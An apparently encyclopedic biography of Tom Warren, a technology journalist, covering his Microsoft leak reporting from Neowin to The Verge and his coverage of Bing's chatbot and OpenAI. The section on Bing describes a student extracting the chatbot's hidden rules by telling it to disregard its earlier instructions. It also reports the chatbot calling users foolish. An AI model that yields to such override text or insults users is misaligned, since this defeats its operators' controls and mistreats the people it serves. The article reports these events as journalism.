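# Tom Warren: From Neowin and WinRumors to Covering Microsoft at The Verge

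## From Neowin to WinRumors and The Verge, 2000–2012

Tom Warren is a technology journalist based in Britain. He is a senior correspondent at The Verge, an American technology news site, where he covers Microsoft and writes the weekly newsletter Notepad. He has written about Microsoft since the early 2000s, and for most of the first decade he did so in his spare time while working in IT at investment banks. He is best known for reporting on software and plans that Microsoft has not yet announced, so how he gets his information, and how far anyone else can check it, matters more than it does for most product reporters.

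Much of the story of Warren's early years comes from his own April 2025 essay, *Why I've covered Microsoft for 25 years*, which begins in his teens. Reports from the time confirm much of the essay and correct a few details, but his memory is the only source for some episodes.

### Leaked builds and Microsoft's lawyers

Microsoft's Windows engineers compiled new versions of the software, called builds, every day and showed outsiders only a few of them. The company issued public test builds of Windows XP, codenamed Whistler, in late 2000, but Warren recalls that the interesting parts were in the daily builds. He was a teenager who assembled his own PCs, and he began to download leaked copies.

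Leaked builds drew readers because enthusiasts could try features months before Microsoft was ready to show them, and news sites could publish screenshots not available in press releases. Microsoft's lawyers had reason to object, since a leaked build is an unlicensed copy of copyrighted software, and an unfinished one that may include features that never ship.

Warren met other people with this hobby on Neowin, a news site and forum for Microsoft enthusiasts. Marcel Klum, Lee Logan and Steven Parker had started it in October 2000 to report on the Whistler builds. By his own account, Warren also helped #crackXP, a group that bypassed Windows XP's product activation, and The Register, a British technology news site, covered the group at the time. This coverage got him interested in writing. He started blogging for Neowin about what worked in Windows and what didn't, and later became its editor-in-chief.

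The blogging brought him sources inside Microsoft. An unnamed source is someone whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish, and a Microsoft employee who leaked unreleased software had good reason to want that protection. The Next Web's *Microsoft fires two employees over Windows 8 leaks [Rumor]* (2011) relayed a forum user's claim that two people had been fired for leaking. It was only a rumour, but any employee thinking of writing to Warren would have understood the risk. Readers cannot judge what an unnamed source was in a position to know, or why the source talked. A leaked build partly solves this problem because, whoever leaked it, other people with the same build can check the reporter's description.

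Microsoft's legal teams usually asked Neowin to take screenshots down, and the site grudgingly complied. But in March 2003, as Warren tells it, Microsoft's legal representatives bypassed Neowin and went to its hosting company to have the site shut down, because a forum member had "leaked" a software development kit, a set of tools for building programs on someone else's system.

Reports from that week are less critical of Microsoft than this account. Neowin's *Microsoft speaks, site goes dark* reprints the opening of CNET's story. An investigator working for Microsoft sent a takedown notice to an upstream internet provider on a Tuesday, apparently over a message that a reader had posted in Neowin's forum. The provider took the whole site offline. Neowin went down late on Thursday and came back on Friday afternoon, after nearly 24 hours by CNET's count. OODA Loop (2003), a digest of security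 news, carried the same account on 11 March.

Neowin's staff gave their account in *Demand for Immediate Take-down (taken literally)*. The email came from a company that Microsoft had hired to look for illegal activity online. Neither Neowin nor IPS, the firm that leased the server, received it before the provider acted. IPS later obtained a copy, which Neowin described as a standard content-removal request that did not warrant a shutdown. The provider had nonetheless deleted the site's database on reading it. Neowin had to restore a backup from 13 February, so it presumably lost about three weeks of posts.

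So Microsoft's contractor asked for some content to be removed, and the provider took the site offline on its own initiative. "Leaked" is also too strong a word, because on 26 February, about a week before the notice, Microsoft (2003) had announced the public beta of the same kit, which was for building peer-to-peer programs on Windows XP. The forum poster may well have passed on copies without permission, which would give Microsoft grounds for a copyright complaint.

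Warren thinks the backlash made Microsoft a little more understanding of online communities. He cites the company's invitation a year later to speak about them at WinHEC, its conference for hardware engineers. There is no second account of the invitation, but it is plausible, since Microsoft might have wanted to hear from fans after helping to knock a popular fan site off the internet. Any change was limited, though. Two years after the Neowin affair, Microsoft was still taking complaints about enthusiast sites to their hosts instead of their owners. BetaNews' *Microsoft Snubs Enthusiast Sites* (2005) quotes a legal letter about Dave's iPaq, a Windows mobile site, which alleged "unlicensed copies" or other unauthorized activity and was evidently meant for the company that ran the servers. The site's owner protested that he had only ever promoted Microsoft's products, and at his own expense.

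### Source code, Longhorn and a day job at a bank

In February 2004 Neowin reported a more serious kind of leak, the source code of Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4. Unlike a build, which people can run, source code lets them read how a program works, which makes it far easier to find weaknesses to attack. Evron (2004), in *W2K source "leaked"?*, sent Neowin's link to a security mailing list on 12 February and warned that the server was busy. A friend had shown Evron the code on encrypted file-sharing networks a couple of days earlier, but Evron was still asking whether anyone could confirm that it was real.

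Microsoft's lawyers soon settled that. Six days later, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Goes After Source Code Downloaders* (2004), they were writing to people who had downloaded the code, and Microsoft had placed alerts in file-sharing programs for anyone who searched for it. Warren, in *Welcome to Notepad, a newsletter on Microsoft’s era-defining bets by Tom Warren*, lists the leak among his important early stories. There is good evidence that Neowin had the story on 12 February, but the evidence for Warren's personal part in it is his own statement, since Evron's message names the site but no author.

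Windows Vista, which Microsoft developed under the codename Longhorn, brought Warren the most material and the most trouble. Development was slow, and Warren recalls that frustrated employees filled his inbox with tips and helped him get unreleased builds, which at one point arrived daily. When Microsoft found out, its lawyers pursued him.

By then he worked at a large investment bank, and he had to tell his boss that Microsoft's lawyers might want access to the bank's machines to check that no trace of Longhorn remained. His boss thought he was joking. Warren insists that "the threat was real" and that it worried him. No letter or contemporary report has surfaced to confirm this, and the essay does not make clear whether the lawyers asked for access or Warren only feared that they would. The letters of 2004 and 2005 do show that Microsoft was pursuing both downloaders and enthusiast sites,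 so the story is consistent with the company's conduct at the time.

Warren says he worked at several multinational investment banks for more than a decade, and his author page, The Verge's *Tom Warren*, describes him as a former enterprise project manager with a background in IT and Windows engineering. His bank work overlapped usefully with his writing. He trained colleagues on new versions of Windows and Office, and he wrote about Windows from the experience of making it work in large organisations. But he found it hard to do both, and a story in the autumn of 2009 tipped the balance.

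### The Hotmail passwords

On 1 October 2009 an anonymous user posted a list of Hotmail addresses and their passwords on Pastebin, a site where programmers share snippets of code. Hotmail was Microsoft's webmail service and the largest in the world. Neowin broke the news four days later. Dissent (2009), in *Confirmed*, reposted the opening of Neowin's story that day and credited it to Warren with the words "Tom Warren reports".

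In his Neowin article, Warren cautiously described a possible "hack" or phishing scheme. (Phishing uses fake messages or websites to trick people into typing in their passwords.) The list was no longer on Pastebin, but Neowin had seen part of it and could confirm that the accounts were genuine and that most appeared to belong to people in Europe. The list held more than 10,000 accounts and covered only names starting with A or B, so Warren suggested that there might be more lists. He did not explain how he had checked the accounts, which matters because the obvious way to test a stolen password is to use it. He reported the matter to Microsoft's security team and to its press offices in Britain and the United States, and he told Hotmail users to change their passwords at once.

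Other newsrooms then checked the story themselves. Fildes (2009), in *Phishing attack targets Hotmail*, reported for BBC News that the BBC had seen a list of 10,028 names and confirmed that the accounts were genuine and mostly European. The article also credited Neowin as the first to publish. The BBC's check of the same evidence is strong outside confirmation for a story of this kind.

Microsoft confirmed the exposure too, and blamed "a likely phishing scheme". Its investigation, it said, had found no breach of its own internal data. There is a technical reason to believe the second part. Zink (2009), in *Hotmail, Yahoo!, Gmail users hacked, but how?*, pointed out that large mail services store each password only as a hash, a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to turn back into it. A thief who broke into the servers would have come away with scrambled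 strings, and the Pastebin list held readable passwords. (Zink worked for Microsoft, on filtering spam, and so was not a neutral party, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.)

The phishing part is less certain, and Warren was right to call it only "possible". Neowin soon updated its story to 20,000 accounts, some of them from other mail services, which suggests that Hotmail was not the only target. Virus Bulletin (2009), a trade publication on malicious software, noted on 9 October that much of the data had probably come from malware on people's computers, and that the scale was "far from spectacular". Zink thought phishing was among the most likely explanations, but was also willing to bet that someone had broken into a badly secured European discussion forum and tried its members' passwords on their email.

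The Register's *10,000 Hotmail passwords mysteriously leaked to web* roughly estimated how many accounts had been stolen in total. If every letter of the alphabet had about 5,500 stolen accounts, like the letters in the sample, the total would be 143,000 out of some 450 million Windows Live accounts, or about three in every ten thousand. The Register also found that Google had cached copies of the same details almost a week before 1 October, and that people on several online forums had been discussing the list.

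Warren writes in the essay that his colleagues cheered him for "discovering" the passwords, but a reader had tipped Neowin off (the article thanks "Chris"), and others had come across the list before that. Warren did a reporter's job: he recognised what the list was, checked it, told Microsoft and published first. Zink's article, which Virus Bulletin published that December, makes a worse error when it opens by stating that the usernames and passwords "were posted on the technology website Neowin". Neowin reported the leak but did not host the list.

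By his own account, Warren appeared on BBC Breakfast, a morning television programme, and then walked into the bank to applause from colleagues who had watched it. Big stories like this one made him think he could one day do the work full time.

### WinRumors

In 2010 Warren took holiday from the bank to go to Barcelona, where Microsoft was unveiling Windows Phone 7, its competitor to the iPhone. Given the interest in the phones and the anticipation of Windows 8, he thought it was time to go out on his own. Late that year he left Neowin and founded WinRumors, a Microsoft news site. He kept his bank job for about another year.

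The trade press noticed Warren quickly. In February 2011, when WinRumors was only a few months old, Redmondmag's *Windows 8 in 2012* (2011) cited his vague suggestion that Windows 8 might tie in more closely with the cloud. The article also included remarks from Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, and a panel of professional analysts.

His most popular work from that year was a video of about 11 minutes showing a tablet running Windows 8 next to an iPad. He filmed it in his hotel room in Anaheim, California, where he had travelled in September 2011 for a first look at Windows 8. The video did not rely on a leak, because Microsoft had released this early version to the public, as BGR pointed out when it featured the video. AppAdvice's *Can Windows 8 Compete With iOS 5?* (2011) called the result "preliminary, at best", because most of the Windows 8 applications did not work yet and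 Apple's software was also a test version. The video was of little use for judging the two products, but people were curious about the tablet, and Warren says it drew more than a million views, a figure that only he has given.

WinRumors published its best reporting near the end of its run. On 12 December 2011 the site revealed that a single text message could shut down a Windows Phone and leave its messaging hub, which handles texts and chats, unusable after the restart. Khaled Salameh found the bug and Warren demonstrated it. Ricker (2011) covered the demonstration for The Verge the next day in *Windows Phone SMS flaw disables messaging with a text*. Messages from Facebook chat or Windows Live Messenger could also trigger the bug, the make of phone did not seem to matter, and the only fix was to wipe the device. WinRumors did not publish the text of the message, and Ricker presumed this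 was because Warren and Salameh were giving the details to Microsoft first.

Microsoft confirmed the problem within a day, and its spokesman Greg Sullivan told the site Phone Scoop that engineers were examining it (Zeman, 2011, *Microsoft Examining SMS Bug*). WinRumors was probably too mild in saying that the bug did not appear to be a security matter, since most people would call it a security problem if a stranger could disable someone's messages remotely. *Windows Phone Vulnerable to Malicious SMS Messages, Facebook Chats* (Rashid, 2011), published in the trade magazine eWeek, described it as a denial-of-service attack, which stops a service from working without stealing anything.

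### The move to The Verge

On 13 December, The Verge announced that it had hired Warren, who had reported the bug that Ricker wrote up the same day. The site had launched on 1 November 2011, so Warren was an early recruit, not a founder. Several of the founders had come from Engadget, a gadget site, and he had competed with them for Microsoft stories for years.

The Verge's *Say hello to our new UK senior editor, Tom Warren of WinRumors!* introduced Warren as a senior editor based in Britain and praised him for breaking "some pretty significant stories" in more than ten years of reporting on Microsoft. Neowin ran a proud notice about its former editor, citing Joshua Topolsky, The Verge's editor-in-chief and co-founder, on the reasons for hiring him. Topolsky expected Warren to "supercharge our coverage of all things Microsoft" and to write about other subjects as well.

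Neither announcement mentions a payment for WinRumors. In May 2024, when he introduced Notepad, Warren wrote that he had sold the site to Vox Media before he joined The Verge full time. Vox Media owned The Verge when it hired him and until the sale reported in June 2026 in *The Verge is sold to Penske Media* (Roush, 2026). A purchase would have made sense, since a new technology site that wanted Warren would hardly want WinRumors to continue as a competitor. But there is no second source for the sale and no published price, and Warren doesn't mention it in his 2025 essay, where he says only that his coverage caught The Verge's attention. The sale is best treated as Warren's own claim, though he was well placed to know whether it happened.

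Warren left corporate IT at the end of 2011 and started at The Verge at the beginning of 2012. A few weeks later, in Barcelona, he filmed a preview of Windows 8 that Microsoft had declined to show him.

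## Windows and Xbox reporting at The Verge, and the Notepad newsletter

### The Windows 8 preview

Microsoft released the Windows 8 Consumer Preview, a public test version, in Barcelona on 29 February 2012. Microsoft (2012) counted more than three million downloads of the previous test version, the Developer Preview, so plenty of readers were waiting for the new one.

Companies often show a product like this to chosen reporters first, usually on condition that nobody publishes before an agreed time. Those reporters get days to use the product and ask about anything that looks broken, and they can have an article ready when most people want to read one. Reporters without early access start work when the others are publishing. The extra time can also change a reviewer's opinion. In Gizmodo's *Windows 8 Consumer Preview Hands On*, the reviewer was annoyed at first that the new Internet Explorer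 put its address bar at the bottom of the screen, but decided after a weekend's use that this was the right place for it on a tablet.

Warren writes in his 2025 essay that the Windows team "blacklisted" him from the preview because he had frustrated it so much in the preceding months. Nobody else has confirmed this, but it fits what others wrote about the team at the time. Redmond Channel Partner's *Channel Watch* (2011) attributed part of Windows 7's success to the way Steven Sinofsky, the head of Windows, controlled what outsiders heard before release, and a reporter who published leaks was working directly against that control.

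Warren says that on the night before the release, he took some Verge colleagues to meet "a Windows developer" outside a Barcelona club, where they filmed a preview build. The phrase could mean a Microsoft engineer or an outsider who wrote programs for Windows. An engineer would have been leaking the company's product, while an outsider might have received the build from Microsoft as a partner or found a leaked copy.

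In The Verge's video *Windows 8 Consumer Preview hands-on* (2012), Warren opens by calling the software an early version and mentions partway through that it isn't the actual consumer preview build. He shows that the desktop no longer has a Start button and that dragging an app to the bottom of the screen closes it. The tablet was offline, so he couldn't open the new app store, and he had to guess at some of what the finished preview would contain. Within hours, viewers could download the actual preview and check what he had said.

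Warren's article, also titled *Windows 8 Consumer Preview hands-on*, covers much more than the video. It describes a working store with apps such as Evernote and Cut the Rope, and explains what happens when you install one. Someone at The Verge had evidently used a fuller copy than the one in the video, perhaps the public release. The article doesn't explain where any of the software came from, and neither it nor the video mentions that Microsoft had refused him access, a story he told 13 years later.

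The article also said that The Verge had already broken the news that Microsoft was moving away from Windows Live and Zune, the brand of its music service. Gizmodo's reviewer objected that, "contrary to reports", Zune wasn't completely dead, because anyone who bought a song still confirmed the purchase through Zune Music. That is a fair correction to anyone who had declared the brand finished, but Warren wrote only that Microsoft was "moving away" from it, which is consistent with the name still appearing at checkout.

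Warren kept reporting on leaks after Microsoft's refusal. That August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Leaked version of Windows 8 reportedly hits Web* cited his report that a copy of the Enterprise edition was circulating before IT professionals were due to receive it. The refusal didn't shut him out for long, and by the autumn he was in New York covering Microsoft's launch of Windows 8 and its Surface tablet. Unlike with the Longhorn leaks, his essay mentions no legal threat over the Barcelona video.

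In 2020, when the pandemic had stopped Warren travelling to events, Microsoft shipped him an Xbox Series X months before the console went on sale. He recalls the review as memorable because he had a long time to test an important product "instead of just a week". He is again the only source, though he has little reason to invent the loan. The Windows team had turned him away and the console presumably came from the Xbox team, so the loan doesn't prove that the company as a whole had forgiven him. It does show how much control Microsoft has over the time reviewers get with its products.

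### Notepad

In May 2024 The Verge began selling Warren's reporting as a separate product, a weekly newsletter about Microsoft called Notepad. The first issue went out on 16 May. In his launch post Warren promised exclusives, analysis, longer interviews and "some gossip from inside the walls of Microsoft's campus". As an example of the gossip, he mentioned a mysterious email list to which someone had added every Michael at Microsoft.

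A subscription cost $7 a month or $70 a year after a free month. A $100 annual subscription also included Command Line, a newsletter by Warren's colleague Alex Heath. People who didn't pay received a digest of Microsoft news, some of Warren's other stories and an occasional preview of a paid issue. To justify the venture, The Verge said that Warren had more than 300,000 followers on social media, had been one of the site's most-read reporters the year before, and had broken "thousands of stories" in over 20 years, though the last figure would be hard to verify.

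In December 2024 The Verge put part of its site behind a subscription that cost $7 a month or $50 a year and included its paid newsletters. The annual price was $20 less than Notepad alone had cost at launch. The paywall has a drawback for reporting that relies on unnamed sources, because many people will read about a Notepad story only in another site's summary, which may leave out how sure Warren was.

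An issue usually consists of a main article followed by "The pad", a list of the week's Microsoft news with his comments. At the end, he asks the newsletter's paying readers for tips like those he once received about Longhorn. In the April 2025 issue, which contained his essay, he asked anyone who had heard about Microsoft's "secret projects" to email him or speak to him confidentially on Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. He also listed Telegram for readers who would "prefer to chat there", but he didn't describe it as confidential. Telegram doesn't encrypt ordinary chats in the same way. The Verge repeats the Signal offer on his author page.

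Warren was a senior editor when The Verge announced Notepad, and the site's staff list still gave that title in December 2025. By May 2026 his author page listed him as a senior correspondent, which describes the job better because he mostly reports. Vox Media agreed to sell The Verge to Penske Media in June 2026.

### Project Kennan

In March 2025, the Microsoft news site Windows Central reported that an Xbox gaming handheld would arrive later that year. Jez Corden wrote that the device was codenamed "Project Keenan" and that Microsoft was working with a PC maker, which he did not name. Other outlets soon ran headlines saying an Xbox handheld was coming in 2025. This was confusing because Phil Spencer, then head of Microsoft's gaming business, had warned the previous November that Microsoft's own handheld was a prototype and a few years away.

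Warren reported in a Verge newsletter the same week that the project was called Kennan, not Keenan, and that Asus was making the device. It would run Windows underneath an interface closer to an Xbox's. He described it as part of a larger plan to merge the two platforms, with a single store and a shared library of Xbox and PC games. Related interface work was codenamed Project Bayside. Android Authority rightly treated his report as a clarification of Corden's, since Windows Central had the story first and Warren corrected the name and identified the manufacturer.

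He attributed the plans to "sources familiar with Microsoft's plans", who could have worked at Microsoft, Asus or elsewhere. One part of the story had a named source, Xbox vice president Jason Ronald, who had told The Verge in January that Microsoft was combining "the best of Xbox and Windows together" and that changes would begin to show later in the year.

The newsletter is also fairly clear about which parts are reporting and which are opinion. Warren writes "I'm told" when describing Asus's part in the project. He calls a 2025 debut only "likely", explaining that the software was unfinished and dates could slip. He writes that he "wouldn't be surprised" if Microsoft let only approved devices run the new interface. He leaves open the big question of whether the handheld would play games made for Xbox consoles.

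Within weeks, Asus hinted publicly at the device with a short video about the next model in its ROG Ally line of handhelds, as Insider Gaming's *ASUS Seemingly Teases Project Kennan Xbox Handheld Ahead Of Reveal* reported. Warren's April issue mentioned hints from both Xbox and Asus. It also reported that Xeno, an enthusiast who searches new versions of Windows for unannounced features, had found the text "Boot into the Full screen experience at device startup" in the gaming parts of recent builds.

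Microsoft and Asus announced the ROG Xbox Ally and a more powerful version, the ROG Xbox Ally X, in June 2025 and released them that October. Everything Warren had reported about the device was correct: Asus built it, it carried the Xbox name, it ran Windows 11 behind a full-screen Xbox interface, and it arrived in 2025. His main question had been whether it would run Xbox console games. At launch, the handhelds ran PC games but could only stream console games. His guess about approved devices was less accurate, because by November Microsoft was offering the same interface on other companies' Windows handhelds.

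The rumoured target price of $499 to $599 for the cheaper model appeared in Android Authority's article, not in Warren's newsletter. The model went on sale in the United States at $599.99.

### A new head of Xbox

Warren's main Xbox story of early 2026 was mostly an account of office politics. Such accounts are harder to verify than product leaks, which can be checked when the product ships.

On a Friday in February, Microsoft announced that Spencer was retiring. Asha Sharma, who had led an AI division called CoreAI, would replace him as head of gaming. Matt Booty, the head of game studios, became chief content officer, and Sarah Bond, the president of Xbox, was leaving. Game File's *Phil Spencer retiring from Xbox* and other coverage reported these changes from the start. Many outsiders had expected Bond to succeed Spencer, so her departure needed explaining.

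For *Inside Microsoft's big Xbox leadership shake-up*, Warren spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees. His sources said Microsoft had planned to announce the changes after the weekend but did so earlier because the news was leaking and IGN, a games site, was about to publish. As a result, some Xbox staff learned of the changes from reporters. The blog Max Frequency (2026) credited Warren with "the back half of the scoop", after IGN. That seems about right, since IGN had the news and Warren reported how it came out.

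Some of his evidence was publicly available. He noted that of the four memos executives sent to staff that Friday, only Spencer's mentioned Bond, and that her own message came hours later. Thurrott's *New Report Details the Reasons for Xbox’s Recent Reorg* also noted that the memos from Booty and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, didn't mention her. It added that Bond would stay for a while as a special adviser to Sharma, a detail missing from Warren's article that makes her exit look a little less abrupt.

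The rest of Warren's account relies on employees he spoke to, most of whom were relieved that Bond was leaving. Several described her as tough to work with and claimed that people who questioned her strategy were soon out, though most praised her skill at making deals with other companies. They blamed her for the effort to move Xbox beyond the console, particularly the "This is an Xbox" advertising campaign, which presented phones and tablets as Xboxes. Warren was told that the campaign offended many staff.

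A dozen people is a good number for a story like this, but they weren't a random sample. Employees with a grievance have more reason to call a reporter, and Warren had written in December 2024 that Bond had "staked her career reputation" on this strategy, so its critics knew whom to contact. The article includes no reply from Bond to the criticism of how she managed people. Warren also states, without citing a source, that she was not really a gamer. His case against the strategy is stronger because some of the evidence is public. Xbox hardware revenue had fallen for three financial years running, and a mobile game store that Bond had announced for July 2024 still hadn't opened.

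Warren reports that Spencer decided in 2025 to leave, but in July of that year Microsoft had answered rumours by insisting that Spencer wouldn't retire "anytime soon". Both could be true if he decided later in the year, but staff who had heard the rumours turned out to be better informed than people who relied on the denial.

Some employees feared that Nadella had appointed Sharma to kill the console. Warren got the impression from his sources that Microsoft wanted a turnaround, and Sharma's early decisions supported that view. By June she had made two big games, *Gears of War: E-Day* and *Clockwork Revolution*, Xbox console exclusives and had told staff that the company remained committed to Helix, its next Xbox.

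### The reset and the July layoffs

That assurance came in a memo from Sharma and Booty, which Microsoft published on 10 June. They announced an "Xbox reset" over the next 100 days. Excluding Activision Blizzard King, the games publisher Microsoft bought in 2023, Xbox had spent more than $20 billion over five years on content, its platform and hardware subsidies, while its annual revenue fell by nearly half a billion dollars. They expected console components for the 2027 holiday season to cost over five times what Xbox had paid two years earlier. IBTimes UK's *Xbox Layoffs Imminent?* pointed out that the memo does not contain the word "layoffs".

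The same day, The Verge's *Xbox warns of a ‘reset’ as it prepares for layoffs* cited people familiar with Microsoft's plans for "significant" cuts at Xbox the following month. The company had been preparing the cuts for weeks and might close a studio or change its line-up of studios. Bloomberg had just reported that the cuts would be "major" and would extend to marketing and other budgets. Its report supports The Verge's, although both may have relied on the same sources. The Verge gave no figure of its own but mentioned a rumour of 1,000 job losses from an episode by Giant Bomb, a games site.

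Microsoft announced the cuts on Monday 6 July. It was eliminating 4,800 jobs across the company, about 2.1% of its workforce, including 1,600 at Xbox. AP's *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, including many at Xbox* (2026) reported that Xbox expected to lose another 1,600 during the financial year that had just begun. That made Xbox's total about 3,200, the figure Sharma gave staff in the memo quoted by Insider Gaming.

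Conditt (2026) reported in *Microsoft's layoffs extend beyond Xbox* that Microsoft cut 3,200 jobs outside gaming that day, separate from the 3,200 at Xbox. If Xbox's second round goes ahead in full, the combined figure will be 6,400, not counting the staff who had accepted voluntary buyouts that spring.

The June report gave the correct month, and "significant" was, if anything, an understatement. The rumoured figure of 1,000 was too low even for the first day. The budget cuts Bloomberg reported also went ahead, as Axios' *Microsoft overhauls Xbox amid broader cuts* (2026) noted a goal of halving payments to outside vendors.

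The Verge had raised two possibilities for the studios, and the milder one came about. Nusca (2026), in *Microsoft's Xbox will cut 3,200 jobs and divest five studios*, listed the studios Xbox was giving up. Compulsion Games and Double Fine Productions would return to their own management, Ninja Theory and Undead Labs would go to new owners, and Arkane, in France, would follow later. According to CGMagazine's *Microsoft Lays Off 4,800 Employees Today, 1,600 Are From XBOX*, Sharma explained that Xbox was "not the best home for every type of studio" and that in a typical year it had lost 64 cents of every dollar it invested.

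## Reporting on Microsoft's AI: Bing, OpenAI's models and Copilot

Warren began covering AI because Microsoft, which he already covered, started putting it into almost everything it sold. In his 2025 essay he remarked that everything Microsoft does now seems tied to AI. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft introduced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot used technology from OpenAI, which had made ChatGPT and had received billions of dollars in investment from Microsoft. Within days, people were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them and called itself Sydney.

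### The hidden rules

A company that runs a chatbot usually puts hidden instructions before each conversation to steer the model's answers. The model receives those instructions and the user's message as one run of text, so a cleverly worded message can sometimes override the instructions or get the model to repeat them. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Bing's chatbot to print its rules by telling it to disregard its earlier instructions and then asking how the text before that message began.

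The rules were public before Warren wrote about them. Willison (2023) quoted several on a blog on 9 February and credited Liu. According to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a wiki article on the chatbot, another user, Marvin von Hagen, replicated the finding the same day. But a chatbot asked for its instructions might invent convincing ones. Von Hagen's success made that less likely, but only Microsoft could confirm whether the rules were real.

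Warren asked Microsoft whether the rules were genuine. *These are Microsoft’s Bing AI secret rules*, published on 14 February, reported that Caitlin Roulston, the company's director of communications, had confirmed they were. Sydney was the internal codename of a chat feature that Microsoft had explored earlier. Roulston said the company was phasing the name out, but it might still "occasionally pop up".

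The article listed 38 rules. Many were about tone, while others limited the chatbot to three web searches per reply and barred it from reproducing copyrighted song lyrics or joking about influential politicians. One forbade it to disclose the name Sydney, but it kept doing so. The last required it to refuse requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". By then the rules were public, and Roulston called them "an evolving list of controls".

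As with the Hotmail passwords in 2009, other people had found the material first, and Warren got it confirmed. He also wrote that hidden instructions were not unusual, which made the story less sinister than a headline about "secret rules" might suggest. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, which sometimes added its own instructions to users' requests to offset racial and gender imbalances in its training data.

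### Where Sydney came from

Roulston did not explain what the earlier chat feature had been. Nine days later, Warren's article *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* traced it back to tests in India in late 2020. He drew on Microsoft's statements, users' posts and unnamed sources, which deserve different degrees of trust.

Microsoft discussed the Indian tests on the record. Roulston told Warren that the feature had used earlier models and that what Microsoft learned from it had informed the new Bing. In a blog post that week, Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, wrote that OpenAI had shared a "game-changing" new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Microsoft connected it to Bing's search results in a system named Prometheus. Ribas also wrote that the team had disagreed over whether to keep Bing looking like a search engine or give people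 a separate place to chat, and Microsoft ended up doing both.

Some Bing users in India and China had noticed the chatbot in the first half of 2021, others saw it call itself Sydney later that year, and one user's screenshot showed the 2021 version. "Secretly" in Warren's headline is a stretch. Microsoft hadn't advertised the tests, but that version's interface included a notice that this was an "experimental AI-powered Chat", and Warren calls the testing public in his opening paragraph.

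In the most damaging post, from November 2022, a user on Microsoft's support forum quoted the chatbot's reply to a threat to report it: "You are either foolish or hopeless." Warren wrote only that users had "apparently" seen such replies, which was appropriate because the quoted text was unverified.

Unnamed sources told Warren that Sydney had shown far less personality until late 2022, and that OpenAI's new model was the breakthrough that let Microsoft offer the chatbot widely. Microsoft had tested a chatbot called Sydney for more than two years, but the version that alarmed people in February 2023 ran on a much newer model. Warren asked Microsoft and OpenAI whether this model was an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced, but neither would say. Microsoft confirmed in March that it was.

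His sources also said that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February but moved the event forward by a couple of weeks to counter Bard, Google's rival chatbot. The claim is plausible, since Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. The change of date would also help to explain why Bing's chatbot was so rough at launch. But Microsoft would have had to learn or guess Google's plans in advance, and Warren's sources are the article's only evidence that it did.

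Two newsrooms covered the same history the next day. In Fortune, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) credited The Verge for Roulston's statement and looked more closely at the forum post. A user named Deepa Gupta wrote the post on 23 November 2022, about eleven weeks before the launch. Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled what others had since encountered. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange and pointed to Ribas's blog post instead.

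According to Mollman, Ben Schmidt, who worked at the mapping firm Nomic, wrote about the post on Mastodon on Monday of that week, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus discussed it in a newsletter on Tuesday. Warren's article appeared on Thursday and mentions neither of them. He was not the first to draw attention to the post, though he may have found it independently.

Matsakis (2023), in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, didn't mention The Verge but obtained a similar statement from Microsoft about the tests in India. This is good confirmation that Warren quoted the company accurately, but it isn't a second source for the history. Matsakis also included a tweet that Warren's article lacked, in which Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, had said the previous Sunday that Sydney had run in several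 markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Parakhin later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

Warren concluded that whatever guardrails Microsoft had developed in its early testing "clearly weren't enough". The chatbot's behaviour after launch supports this on its own. Microsoft had already limited people to five questions per session and 50 a day, because long conversations could lead the chatbot into an unintended tone. The November post supports a further criticism, that Microsoft missed a warning. Matsakis was more forgiving about this, and thought executives could be excused for not reading a few forum posts. But Matsakis thought they should still have expected trouble, because Microsoft had pulled its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of racist and sexist messages.

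Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had said in defence that month that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but if Gupta's post is genuine, a user had already discovered this one during a limited public test, and the support representative who answered the post did not know what it was about.

Warren complained that Microsoft had "neutered" the chatbot and that its answers were now very basic. But he was not hostile to the product, and he expected daily and weekly updates to improve it.

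### OpenAI's release dates

Covering Microsoft helped Warren report on OpenAI's plans, because people at Microsoft had reason to know OpenAI's schedule and some of them talked to him. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its Azure data centres and sold access to them, so its engineers had to prepare for each release. By Warren's account in 2025, Microsoft also received 20% of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT and from selling developers access to its models.

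On 24 October 2024 Warren and his colleague Kylie Robison reported that OpenAI planned to release a model codenamed Orion by December. They cited a source who said that researchers had celebrated the end of its training with a happy hour in September (The Verge, 2024). They noted that this fitted a cryptic post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looked forward to the "winter constellations". The article included a screenshot, credited to Warren, of ChatGPT guessing that the post referred to Orion. The guess was worthless as evidence, and they acknowledged that ChatGPT had also wrongly claimed that the letters could be rearranged to spell "Orion".

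Altman publicly dismissed the report as "fake news" and "random fantasy". OpenAI's formal response was narrower and did not deny that the model existed. The Decoder (2024) reported that a spokesperson told The Verge the company would not release a model codenamed Orion that year.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, first to subscribers who paid $200 a month. The Verge had the codename right, but its December date was about two months early. It is harder to say whether OpenAI ever planned a December release. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) reports that, according to two former employees, the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5, but it never showed a large enough improvement. OpenAI could easily have dropped a planned date for that reason. This makes it more believable that the October report described a real plan, but doesn't prove it.

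Warren's next forecast was much closer. He reported that GPT-4.5 could arrive the following week and GPT-5 in May, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 May Arrive Next Week* (2025) repeated both dates. GPT-4.5 came out a week later, but GPT-5 missed the May date, and in late July Warren gave a new date of early August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) is dated 7 August.

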